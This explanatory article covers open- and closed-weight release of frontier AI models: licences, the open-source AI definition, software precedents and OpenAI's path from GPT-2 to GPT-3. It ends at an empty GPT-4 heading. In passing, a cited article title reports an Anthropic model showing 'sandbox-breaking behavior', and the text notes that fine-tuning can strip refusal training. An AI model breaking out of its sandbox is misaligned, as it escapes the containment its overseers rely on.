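# Open and closed release of frontier AI models: strategies and arguments from 2023 to 2026

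## What open and closed release mean

In an open release, the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can download them, run the model on their own computers and change it. In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and other people use the model through an app or a paid programming interface (API). The choice matters most for frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability available at the time. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private, while Amazon, France's Mistral and several Chinese developers have published the weights of large models.

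The labels "open" and "closed" oversimplify how AI models are released. A language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots and coding assistants, has several parts, and its developer decides separately whether to publish each one. Companies often call a model open when they have published only one part.

### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text and predicts what follows, one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The architecture specifies which operations the model applies, in what order, and how many adjustable numbers they contain. The training data is the text, code and often images from which the model learns. The training code runs this data through the architecture, compares each prediction with what came next, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, repeating this a very large number of times. The weights, or parameters, are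 the final values of these numbers. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token, according to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026).

Running a finished model requires its weights, its architecture and inference code, which loads the weights and produces output. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, uses "model" to mean these three components together, excluding training data and training code. A company can therefore release a complete working model without disclosing how it was made.

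Refusal training, a safeguard against harmful use, changes a model's weights, so its effect is included in every download, while safeguards such as filters and monitoring run separately on the provider's servers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes separate safeguards for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in which classifiers block high-risk cybersecurity requests and most biology research tasks, and an older Claude model answers instead. When Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4, it warned that they would not include the safeguards on its own servers and that teams hosting the model must build their own, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. The article also reports Mistral's claim that the model refuses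 96.6% of harmful requests on three standard tests, a figure that applies to the model as released, before anyone has tried to retrain it.

Developers withhold different parts of an AI system for different reasons. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), a study from Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, gives intellectual property, consent and privacy as reasons for withholding data. For training code and settings, it gives competition, intellectual property and fear of misuse.

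An application programming interface (API) lets other people's programs send requests to a model on the provider's servers, usually for a fee per token. The weights stay on those servers, so the provider can log requests, limit their number and cut off a customer.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model to change what it does, for instance to improve its legal drafting or its command of a minority language. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, and fine-tuning can also undo refusal training. Some providers sell fine-tuning through an API without releasing the weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

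Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It requires only those outputs, so closed models can be distilled too. Anthropic describes unauthorised distillation of its Claude models as illicit and tries to block it.

### From internal use to full open source

Solaiman arranged the options along a gradient of six levels, from fully closed to fully open, using systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. As a developer opens a system further, outsiders can audit and study it more easily, but the developer has more difficulty controlling what people do with it. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues accordingly called the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). The table gives a version of the range that fits the releases of 2026.

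| Step | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing; they may not know that the model exists | Flamingo (Google) |
| Restricted release | Approved organisations use the model on servers that the developer controls | Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) |
| General API access | Any customer sends requests; the weights stay with the provider | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) |
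| Open weights, custom licence | Anyone downloads, runs and modifies the model, within conditions | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) |
| Open weights, permissive licence | The same, with almost no conditions | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) |
| Full open source | Anyone studies and rebuilds the model from its weights, code and data | Olmo 3 (Ai2) |

Outsiders know of an internal model only if its developer chooses to announce it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, still uses Flamingo, a model from 2022, as its example of an internal model.

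The two Claude entries are the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to the general public with strict safeguards. Organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards, through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the same split for the previous version. A step on the range therefore describes a release, and one model can have several releases.

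Ergo occupies two steps, because customers can either download its weights or pay Amazon $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens to run it. An open release can serve a company that earns its money from other products. A complement is a product that raises demand for another when it becomes cheaper, as cheap petrol does for cars. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a Harvard lecture by a researcher who helped build Ai2's OLMo models, lists making complements cheap as one of large companies' motives for supporting open models. Amazon, for example, rents out computers on which its customers can run Ergo.

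Developers can also change how open they are over time. In a staged release, the developer publishes a model in steps, starting with smaller or weaker versions. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, publishing four sizes over nine months and using the time between releases to study possible harms.

### Licences

Downloadable weights come with a licence that sets the terms for using them. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people use, modify and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek uses MIT for its models, and OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 in 2025. The Linux Foundation wrote a newer permissive licence, OpenMDW, to cover weights, data and code together.

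Custom licences add conditions, and Lambert sorts the common ones by type. Some set a revenue threshold. For example, a company that sells access to Kimi K3 needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI once its revenue passes $20 million. Others require branding, such as "Built with Llama" on products that use Meta's Llama models, though Lambert thinks these requirements have mostly failed to take hold. Acceptable-use policies forbid certain purposes. Google also reserved a right to restrict use remotely in its terms for the first three generations of Gemma, though it is hard to see how it could do so once a model is on someone else's computer. It moved Gemma 4 to Apache 2.0. Courts have tested few of these conditions.

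### The open-source definition

"Open source" had a settled meaning in software long before companies applied the term to AI. In 2024, the Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition to extend that meaning to AI systems. The definition requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it and share it. So that people can exercise these freedoms, the developer must supply the parameters, the complete source code for training and running the system, and "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

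Most models that companies call open fail the definition in one of two ways. The more common problem is missing material, which a permissive licence does not fix. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data information that the definition calls for. Other models fail because of their licence. An acceptable-use policy conflicts with use "for any purpose", so on a plain reading Ergo's terms alone would disqualify it, whatever Amazon disclosed about its data.

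The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of explanatory answers, reports that volunteers tried the definition on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, and nearly all of these came from research groups and non-profit organisations. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and xAI's Grok failed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms. The initiative does not certify models, and people still use the term "open-source AI" loosely. For example, slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a European network for open-source offices, listed BLOOM and Falcon as open-source AI.

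Some critics think the definition is too lax. They hold that a system is not open source unless its developer releases all the training data, because otherwise nobody can fully reproduce or inspect it. The initiative answers that privacy and copyright law often let developers train on data they may not share, such as medical records, and that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. The definition still requires developers to share whatever data they lawfully can, say where others can obtain data available elsewhere, and describe in detail any data that others cannot obtain. The critics have a point, because a description of a dataset is a poor substitute for the data when someone wants to reproduce a model or learn why it behaves as it does. The disagreement makes little difference for the commercial models in dispute, because they do not meet the initiative's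 standard either.

### Weights and methods are separate decisions

A developer can publish a model's weights and the methods it used to make them, but debates about openness often don't distinguish between the two. The weights help people who want to use or adapt the model, and the methods help those who want to build the next one, including competitors.

Many companies release a model's weights with only some of the methods used to build it, or none. James Landay, director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), calls this "open distribution" in HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), meaning that people can run the model but cannot see what its developer trained it on. Nvidia is a halfway case because it releases much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models.

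A developer can also publish its methods and withhold the weights. In 2021 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described the architecture, training data and results of its language model Gopher in a long paper, but it never released the weights, so Solaiman classes Gopher as fully closed. Google researchers likewise published the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, and every competitor could build on it. Landay bases his case for open science on such papers. He may be right that they mattered more than any release of weights, but the laboratories had less to lose by publishing when they wrote them.

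Ai2, a non-profit institute, published both weights and methods with Olmo 3, while Anthropic publishes neither for Claude Fable 5.2. Closed developers still commonly publish a system card, a report on a model's tests and risks, but it may contain little about how they trained the model.

### What a developer can take back

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterwards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight releases "one-directional", an admission made somewhat more credible by the fact that Z.ai, which publishes the weights of its GLM models, co-wrote the document. Bengio and colleagues explain that websites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which stops casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can still run it or post it elsewhere. The host of a closed model can also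 fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas the publisher of weights can only offer a new version and hope that people adopt it.

Weights that a developer keeps private can still leak. In 2022, Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, planned to let people use the model on its servers before releasing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

Open release also protects users who have a copy of a model from losing access to it. In 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, and customers lost access at the same time. Someone with a copy of Kimi K3 can keep using it whatever Moonshot AI or a government later decides. Open release is irreversible only for the model released, so a company can still withhold that model's successor.

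The danger of an irreversible release depends on its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Marginal risk depends partly on the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it.

### Main releases, 2023 to 2026

- February 2023: Meta releases the weights of LLaMA to researchers.
- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4 as a closed model.
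- July 2023: Meta publishes the weights of Llama 2 under a custom licence.
- December 2023: Mistral publishes the weights of Mixtral.
- July 2024: Meta publishes the weights of Llama 3.1.
- January 2025: DeepSeek publishes the weights of R1, which performs comparably to OpenAI's closed o1 on a number of benchmarks.
- August 2025: OpenAI publishes gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and releases GPT-5 as a closed model.
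- November 2025: Ai2 releases Olmo 3 with weights, data and code.
- April 2026: Anthropic gives about 150 organisations a preview of Mythos, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026).
- June 2026: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and keeps Mythos 5 restricted; Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2.
- July 2026: Moonshot AI publishes the weights of Kimi K3.
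- September 2026: OpenAI begins to roll out GPT-6 Astra as a closed model.
- November 2026: Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Mistral has by then opened the weights of Large 4.
- December 2026: Amazon publishes the weights of Ergo.

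## Earlier contests between open and proprietary platforms

Companies that release model weights often justify the practice by citing older technology that its makers gave away. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited Linux and Apple's control over iOS when he argued for releasing Llama, and technology companies cited open source in a 2026 letter opposing restrictions on open-weight models. The usual precedents are Linux, which competed with Unix and Windows; Android, which competed with iOS; and two projects that Meta began, the Open Compute Project and PyTorch. In each case, companies funded free technology because it helped them earn money elsewhere.

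### Linux against Unix and Windows

In the 1990s, companies such as Sun and HP sold their own versions of Unix, an operating system for servers and workstations, while Microsoft sold Windows. Linus Torvalds, a Finnish student, published the first version of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, in 1991. He soon put it under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone use, change and sell the code but requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share their changes on the same terms. Companies such as Red Hat could sell support for Linux but could not make it proprietary.

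In August 1998 a Microsoft engineer, Vinod Valloppillil, wrote a confidential memo about the threat from open-source software. It leaked to Eric Raymond, a programmer and open-source advocate, who published it around Halloween with his own comments as *Halloween Document I* (Valloppillil, 1998). Microsoft confirmed that the memo was authentic (Salon, 1998) but dismissed it as an engineering study that did not set policy. A second leaked memo covered Linux in more detail.

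Valloppillil considered open-source software a "direct, short-term revenue and platform threat", mainly in servers. A server does a few well-defined jobs, such as storing files or sending out web pages, and exchanges data with other computers in agreed, public formats called protocols. A company could therefore replace a Windows server with a Linux one and its staff might not notice. He thought desktop computers were safer because people use them for many different tasks and care more about ease of use. He also expected volunteers to work well while copying an existing product, which he compared to following another car's tail lights, but to struggle once they had caught up.

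He proposed that Microsoft extend the common protocols and create new ones to make it harder for free programs to interoperate. Raymond considered this the most dangerous idea in the memo because it would work only by taking away customers' ability to switch.

Valloppillil was right about the two markets. Linux displaced most commercial Unix and now runs much of the web and all 500 of the world's fastest supercomputers, while Windows kept the desktop. He was wrong about what would happen once Linux caught up, because companies began to pay programmers to work on it. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for 6.19*, counted 2,141 developers and 227 known employers that contributed to one 70-day kernel release. Intel's staff wrote the largest share of the changes, 11.1%, and people with no employer wrote 3.9%. Torvalds still heads the project but relies on maintainers to review other people's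 work. Most maintainers have corporate jobs, which gives their employers some informal influence. Meta's staff wrote 2.6% of the changes in that release but gave 11.8% of the approvals that maintainers add to other people's code.

Microsoft changed its position slowly. In 2001 Steve Ballmer, then its chief executive, called Linux "a cancer" that attached itself to everything it touched, according to ITPro's *Microsoft admits it was wrong about open source*. He was presumably referring to the GPL's sharing requirement. In 2020 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, admitted that the company had been "on the wrong side of history", according to The Register (2020). By then Microsoft owned GitHub, where many open-source developers keep their code, and rented out Linux machines through Azure, its cloud business. Its staff wrote 3% of the changes that Corbet counted. Smith may well have been sincere,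 but the admission did little harm to Microsoft's business, since free operating systems now brought customers to its cloud, and the company still sells Windows as a closed product.

### Making complements cheap

Valloppillil had already noticed why some hardware companies paid programmers to write free software. Cobalt, which sold small servers, aimed to charge about $1,000 for a complete machine, while Windows NT Server alone cost $800. Free software let Cobalt keep money that would otherwise have gone to Microsoft.

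The software developer Joel Spolsky argued in *Strategy Letter V*, a 2002 essay on his website, Joel on Software, that a company gains when several competitors sell near-identical versions of its product's complement, a product used with it. He reasoned that competition pushes the complement's price down towards cost, which raises demand for the company's own product. "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements," he wrote. On this account, IBM funded open-source software because it was becoming a consulting business, and clients who spent less on software had more to spend on advice.

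Opening a platform can also hurt the company that does it. IBM published the technical details of its personal computer so that other firms would make cheap add-in cards, and they did. But IBM licensed its operating system from Microsoft on terms that let Microsoft sell the same system to IBM's imitators. Computers became interchangeable and cheap, and Microsoft collected a fee on each copy of the system. Spolsky thought Sun was making an even worse mistake by undermining prices on both sides of its business. It sold hardware, but it gave away software and promoted Java, a programming language meant to run on any hardware. Oracle bought the struggling company in 2010.

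The argument is more useful for explaining a decision afterwards than for proving its motive. Spolsky conceded that his account of why Netscape released its browser's source code in 1998 was shaky, because Microsoft's browser was already free and Netscape's managers may simply have gone along with their programmers. He also noted that a free product can fail to become a commodity if switching to it is troublesome. StarOffice was free but still struggled against Microsoft Office, whereas he could switch from an IBM computer to a Dell by moving the hard drive.

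AI models probably fall between these cases. A programmer can often switch an application to a different model by changing a few lines of code, but then has to check that the application still works properly.

### Android against iOS

Google bought the start-up behind Android in 2005, and the first Android phone went on sale in 2008, a year after Apple's iPhone. Apple reserves iOS for its own devices and earns most of its money by selling them. Google publishes Android's code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so a manufacturer can build a phone on it without paying a fee or sharing its changes. Google earned most of its money from search advertising. A free operating system helped put cheap phones in many more hands, and it reduced the risk that Apple or Microsoft would control access to Google's search engine.

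The public code leaves out the apps that most buyers expect, including the Play Store, from which they install other apps. Google licenses these separately, and it used the licences to keep control. *The Court of Justice upholds Google's fine of around €4.1 billion* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, sets out the conditions that the European Commission challenged:

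- A manufacturer that wanted the Play Store had to pre-install Google Search and the Chrome browser.
- To get the licences for Search and the Play Store, it had to promise not to sell devices running versions of Android that Google had not approved.
- Google shared advertising revenue with manufacturers and network operators that agreed not to pre-install a rival search service on a set range of devices.

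Manufacturers' promise not to sell unapproved versions did most to limit Android's openness. The Apache licence allows anyone to develop a separate version, or fork, from Android's published code, but a manufacturer that sold a single phone with a fork risked losing the Play Store on all its other phones. Amazon made a fork called Fire OS for its own devices but could not get any other manufacturer to use it, according to Fortune (2018).

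In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over Android. A lower EU court annulled the part of the decision about revenue sharing and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion, and the Court of Justice confirmed that sum in July 2026. Cleary Gottlieb's *General Court Partially Annuls European Commission Decision in Google Android* explains that Google's ban on unapproved versions of Android applied to those that fell short of a baseline compatibility standard. A shared standard lets developers write an app once for many phones, but the judges rejected Google's justifications because the agreements were likely to shrink the market for other versions and strengthen Google's dominance.

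A US court later barred Google from making any app licence depend on the placement of Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, according to the Justice Department. Gemini is Google's AI assistant, so the order also stops Google from using these licences to favour its AI products.

Google controls the timing of Android's releases too. In 2025 it moved all Android development into private but promised to keep publishing the code (Android Authority, *Google will develop the Android OS fully in private, and here's why*, 2025). In 2026 it cut code releases from four a year to two. Google told Android Authority that this would simplify development and make the code more stable, and that monthly security fixes would continue (*Google will now only release Android source code twice a year*, 2026). OSNews (2026) called the change a step in the "slow killing" of the open project. The licence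 is as permissive as before, but anyone building a fork now waits longer for Google's improvements.

Android did not drive out iOS. In 2018, Android ran on about 80% of European smartphones and iOS on the rest. Apple still does very well with its smaller share because it sells expensive phones and keeps a commission on many app purchases.

### Open Compute and PyTorch

Meta, then called Facebook, began the Open Compute Project in 2011 by publishing designs for its servers and for a data centre in Oregon. It sold advertising, not servers, so it lost no sales by sharing the designs with competitors. If other large buyers adopted them, manufacturers could make the hardware in greater volume and compete for the orders. Microsoft and Google later joined. An independent foundation now runs the project, and many large data-centre operators use its designs. Facebook estimated in 2014 that this work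 had saved it $1.2 billion over three years.

Facebook (now Meta) released PyTorch, a software toolkit for building and training neural networks, in 2017. Its main competitor, Google's TensorFlow, was also free, so PyTorch's success is weak evidence that open products beat proprietary ones. Researchers came to prefer PyTorch, and OpenAI adopted it as its standard toolkit in 2020. Meta benefited because new research often arrived as PyTorch code, new employees already knew the toolkit, and chip makers worked to make it run fast on their products. In 2022 Meta handed the project to a foundation with Google, Microsoft and Amazon on its board. Meta gave up formal control, but its engineers continued to write much of the code.

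Meta needed server designs and a toolkit for its own use, so publishing them added little to its costs. The same reasoning applies to a company that trains a model for its own products and then releases it, provided competitors do not gain more from the model than the company does.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a customer will pay at most $100 a month for an application and the AI model it needs together. If the model costs $60, the seller of the application can charge $40. If the seller instead trains a model and releases the weights, so that the customer pays only $10 a month for a computer to run it, the seller can charge $90. It gains $50 a month, or $600 a year, from each customer, so it would recover a training cost of $500 million in a year with about 833,000 customers.

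This assumes that nobody else sells a similar application. Rivals can use the free model too, and will cut prices to win customers. If competition pushes the price of the application from $90 to $55, the seller gains $15 a month instead of $50 and needs about 2.8 million customers. If the price falls back to $40, the customers keep the whole saving. Lower prices may also attract people who refused to pay $100, and the seller can use what it earns from them to help cover the cost of training.

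| Price the seller can charge after the release | Extra income per customer per year | Customers needed to recover $500 million in a year | Customers needed to recover $5 billion in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | $600 | 833,000 | 8.3 million |
| $55 | $180 | 2.8 million | 27.8 million |
| $40 | $0 | Existing customers never repay it | Existing customers never repay it |

A $5 billion training run requires ten times as many customers. A company with three billion users could still recover the sum by gaining $1.67 a year from each, but a start-up with a few million customers could not recover it this way.

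Better figures would not fix the weakness in this example. The seller could train the same model, keep the weights private and still charge $90, while its rivals went on paying $60 for somebody else's model. It could also wait for another company to release a good model and save the cost of training. So the complement argument better explains why a company would want cheap models to exist than why it would pay to train one and give it away. Releasing the weights makes more sense for a firm that gains when others use the model, such as Nvidia, which sells chips for running models.

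### Where model weights differ from software

Linux improves because outsiders send in changes and maintainers merge them into a shared version, which spreads the cost of development over hundreds of employers. Outsiders improve open-weight models too, by fine-tuning them or writing faster software to run them, but a developer has no simple way to merge thousands of separately fine-tuned models into one better model. The developer can learn from what outsiders discovered, but it usually pays for the next training run itself. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said of open models in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, from the analyst firm RedMonk, uses his remark to make the same point about cost. Amazon nevertheless published the weights of Ergo a year later, as a complement to its cloud business.

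Copying weights costs almost nothing, as with software, but running a large model is expensive. In 1998 Valloppillil noted that people ran Linux on old machines in back closets. Few people could run Kimi K3 at home, because it has 2.8 trillion parameters. Most users will pay a company to host it, at a cost RedMonk puts at roughly a third of that of Anthropic's Fable 5. Cheaper models presumably increase demand for other products, much as cheap software did. However, the host that collects the fee may not be the company that paid for the training. The revenue threshold in Moonshot AI's licence for K3 looks like an attempt to recover some of the training cost.

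Engineers can also read and repair source code. Valloppillil described how the internet provider UUNET fixed a flaw in its Linux machines within 24 hours of the first public attack. But nobody can find a dangerous behaviour in a model by reading its weights line by line, and retraining it to remove one behaviour may alter others. Publishing the training data and code would help, but few developers publish them in full.

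Models also go out of date much faster. Developers have been adding to the Linux kernel since 1991, and if a company stops contributing, others can carry on from the same code. Someone with an abandoned model still has the weights, but would need data and a great deal of computing power to build a much better successor. Open weights therefore protect users better against losing a model than against being left with an outdated one.

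Open-weight AI most resembles the older cases in its commercial motive. RedMonk calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model", and companies with another source of income can sustain the tactic for longer. Android also shows better than Linux how much control such a company may keep. A developer can publish every weight of a model and still decide when the next version appears, which apps come with it and whether its own cloud service gets new features first.

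## OpenAI from 2015 to GPT-4: from publishing to withholding

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, moved most of the way from open to closed release in a little over seven years. It began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that encouraged its researchers to publish. In March 2023 it released GPT-4 without saying how large the model was or what text it was trained on. At first OpenAI said it withheld work mainly because of the danger of misuse. For GPT-4 it also cited competition, which had worried its founders for years.

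### The founding promise

In its founding post, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit with no need to earn a financial return. It said it would "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Fortune (2015) reported the same day that the founders seemed worried about commercial interests guiding AI research, even when researchers published their results.

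This promise was looser than many people later remembered. OpenAI encouraged publication without requiring it, and the founders did not mention releasing trained models. But Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the two co-chairs, were praising open-source AI in interviews at the time, which probably led the public to expect more openness than OpenAI had promised in the post.

OpenAI made a firmer commitment on an undated mission page from its early years, when Musk was still a sponsor. It wrote that it would "not keep information private for private benefit", but that in the long term it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns.

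### The email of January 2016

Three weeks after OpenAI was founded, Musk forwarded Altman and Ilya Sutskever, its research director, a message from someone who thought their enthusiasm for open-source AI was dangerous. The writer pointed them to an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Sutskever replied within the hour. OpenAI released the exchange in March 2024 after Musk sued it, and a GitHub user posted a copy (sdan, 2024).

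Sutskever summarised the essay's argument, which assumes that AI will undergo a "hard takeoff", improving very suddenly to far beyond human ability, and that a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one. If both assumptions hold, a laboratory that publishes everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous group with enormous computing power to build the unsafe system.

He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. In his view, the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". According to OpenAI (2024), Musk answered "Yup". The main text of OpenAI's post ends the quotation just before the bracketed remark.

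OpenAI therefore did not invent the safety argument in 2023 to excuse a commercial decision. But Sutskever also had a practical reason for openness. A new laboratory competing with Google for researchers could offer them the freedom to publish, and this advantage would shrink once it had hired them. Outsiders who read the founding post did not know that OpenAI planned to publish less later.

### Money and the Charter

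In early 2017 the founders realised that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, would cost billions of dollars a year. The founding post had announced $1 billion in commitments, a figure Musk had proposed so that OpenAI would not look hopeless beside Google and Facebook. OpenAI said in 2024 that the non-profit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

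In January 2018 someone whose name OpenAI redacted from the published emails wrote to Musk that OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google on its budget. The writer warned that continuing to do research in the open might be helping Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance and apply it at a larger scale. Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, and called it "exactly right", though he was mainly endorsing its proposal that Tesla fund OpenAI.

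OpenAI left this argument out of the Charter that it published a few months later. It said there that it currently published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. It also wrote that it would need substantial resources and had to stay at the cutting edge of AI to influence how the technology affected society. OpenAI did not say that these aims would conflict with publishing, though a sceptical reader could have guessed that they would.

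### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI first applied the Charter's warning to a language model in February 2019. Its *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code.

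OpenAI feared that people would use the full GPT-2 model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. The model was impressive for its time but unreliable. It produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but hoped that few would do so at first, giving the field time to discuss the implications.

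| Date in 2019 | Model released | What OpenAI released or did alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes; access to the two larger models for selected partners |
| August | 774 million | A research report and a model agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A tool for detecting GPT-2's text |

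Synced (2019) reported the final release of GPT-2 the day it happened. OpenAI had first given slightly lower parameter counts for the three smaller models, so older accounts use 117, 345 and 762 million.

Between releases, OpenAI and its partners studied how people might misuse the model. In August OpenAI reported a Cornell University study in which 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had first selected the better samples, as a propagandist would. For the final release, Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of text from different sizes of the model. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. OpenAI took the small gain over the 774-million-parameter version as a reason to release the full model.

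Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low a rate for the detector to be used alone. If 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly, it flags 95 machine-written articles and 495 human ones, so about five in six flagged articles are human-written.

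In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported that OpenAI had found no strong evidence of actual misuse of GPT-2. OpenAI's staff had monitored public websites and forums known for disinformation or hate campaigns. The people they found discussing misuse had little technical understanding, and most of the discussion had died down by May. This method was reasonable for finding amateur spammers, but Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that it could not detect a skilled criminal group or a state. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

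### Whether OpenAI overstated the danger

Many academic researchers objected as soon as OpenAI announced GPT-2, some in tweets collected by Packt Hub. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, told OpenAI that it was doing the "opposite of open" by spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing its work. Mark Riedl thought the work was good but that withholding the model inflated its importance. The press was partly to blame for the alarm. Mitchell, a computer scientist, called one headline about an AI "too dangerous to release" overwrought, and OpenAI's own language had been more cautious.

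Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, took the decision more seriously. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) estimated the cost of reproducing the model. The previous GPT had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, and GPT-2 was about ten times larger, so somebody could rent 80 processors for a month for about $50,000. Trial and error might double that to $100,000. A government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford this, but a small research group that wanted to study or counter such campaigns might not be able to. But he also thought a sudden release would resemble publishing a software flaw before anyone could fix it, and he said he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

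His prediction that others would soon reproduce GPT-2 proved correct. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. One student in Munich decided against publishing his version after talking to other researchers. But Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter model, OpenGPT-2, before OpenAI released the original. The last stage of the delay therefore did little to stop anyone determined to get such a model.

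*OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in the online AI magazine The Gradient, defended OpenAI on the grounds that progress in AI was sustainable only if researchers considered how people might misuse the models they released. This is a fair defence of the process, but it does not show that GPT-2 itself was dangerous. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) conceded that the fear about GPT-2 had been "misplaced", but credited it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing gradually stronger systems so that society can adapt to each. OpenAI's mistake did little harm, since the delay lasted only nine months and produced useful research. OpenAI had no product to protect in 2019, and it eventually released everything except the full dataset and the training code.

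### GPT-3: access for a fee

A month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI created a for-profit company under the non-profit's control. Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *The OpenAI Mission* that OpenAI needed the new structure to raise more capital. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

In May 2020 OpenAI published a detailed paper on GPT-3, its next language model. The paper gave the model's architecture, its size of 175 billion parameters, and the mixture of web pages, books and Wikipedia articles in its training data. OpenAI did not release the weights. In June it began giving selected developers access through an API, which it would charge for.

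OpenAI gave three reasons for this choice when it launched the API. Revenue would pay for its research, including safety work. Large models were so expensive to run that only big companies could benefit from the weights, but smaller companies could afford an API. The API would also give OpenAI some control over misuse.

OpenAI did exercise control over how GPT-3 was used. In 2021, Wired reported that OpenAI had pressed the developer of AI Dungeon, a text game built on GPT-3, to act after finding that players were generating sexual content involving children.

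The cost argument is weaker. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3's weights fill 350 gigabytes, and the largest data-centre chip that Nvidia launched in spring 2020 held 40, so a user needed at least nine such chips to load the model. This is a good reason to offer an API, but it does not explain why OpenAI did not give the weights to other cloud companies, which could have offered cheaper access. OpenAI had also trained seven smaller versions for the paper, and it released none of them. The smallest had 125 million parameters, about the size of the first GPT-2 model OpenAI had released. It could run on a laptop, and releasing it would have added almost no risk. Revenue is a better explanation than cost or risk for withholding these smaller models.

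In September 2020 OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Microsoft could use the underlying model in its own products, while other customers still had only the API. The exclusivity had a commercial purpose, since trusting Microsoft to handle the weights responsibly would justify giving it a licence but not denying one to others. Musk, who had left the board in 2018, complained on Twitter that the deal seemed the opposite of open.

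### The GPT-4 technical report

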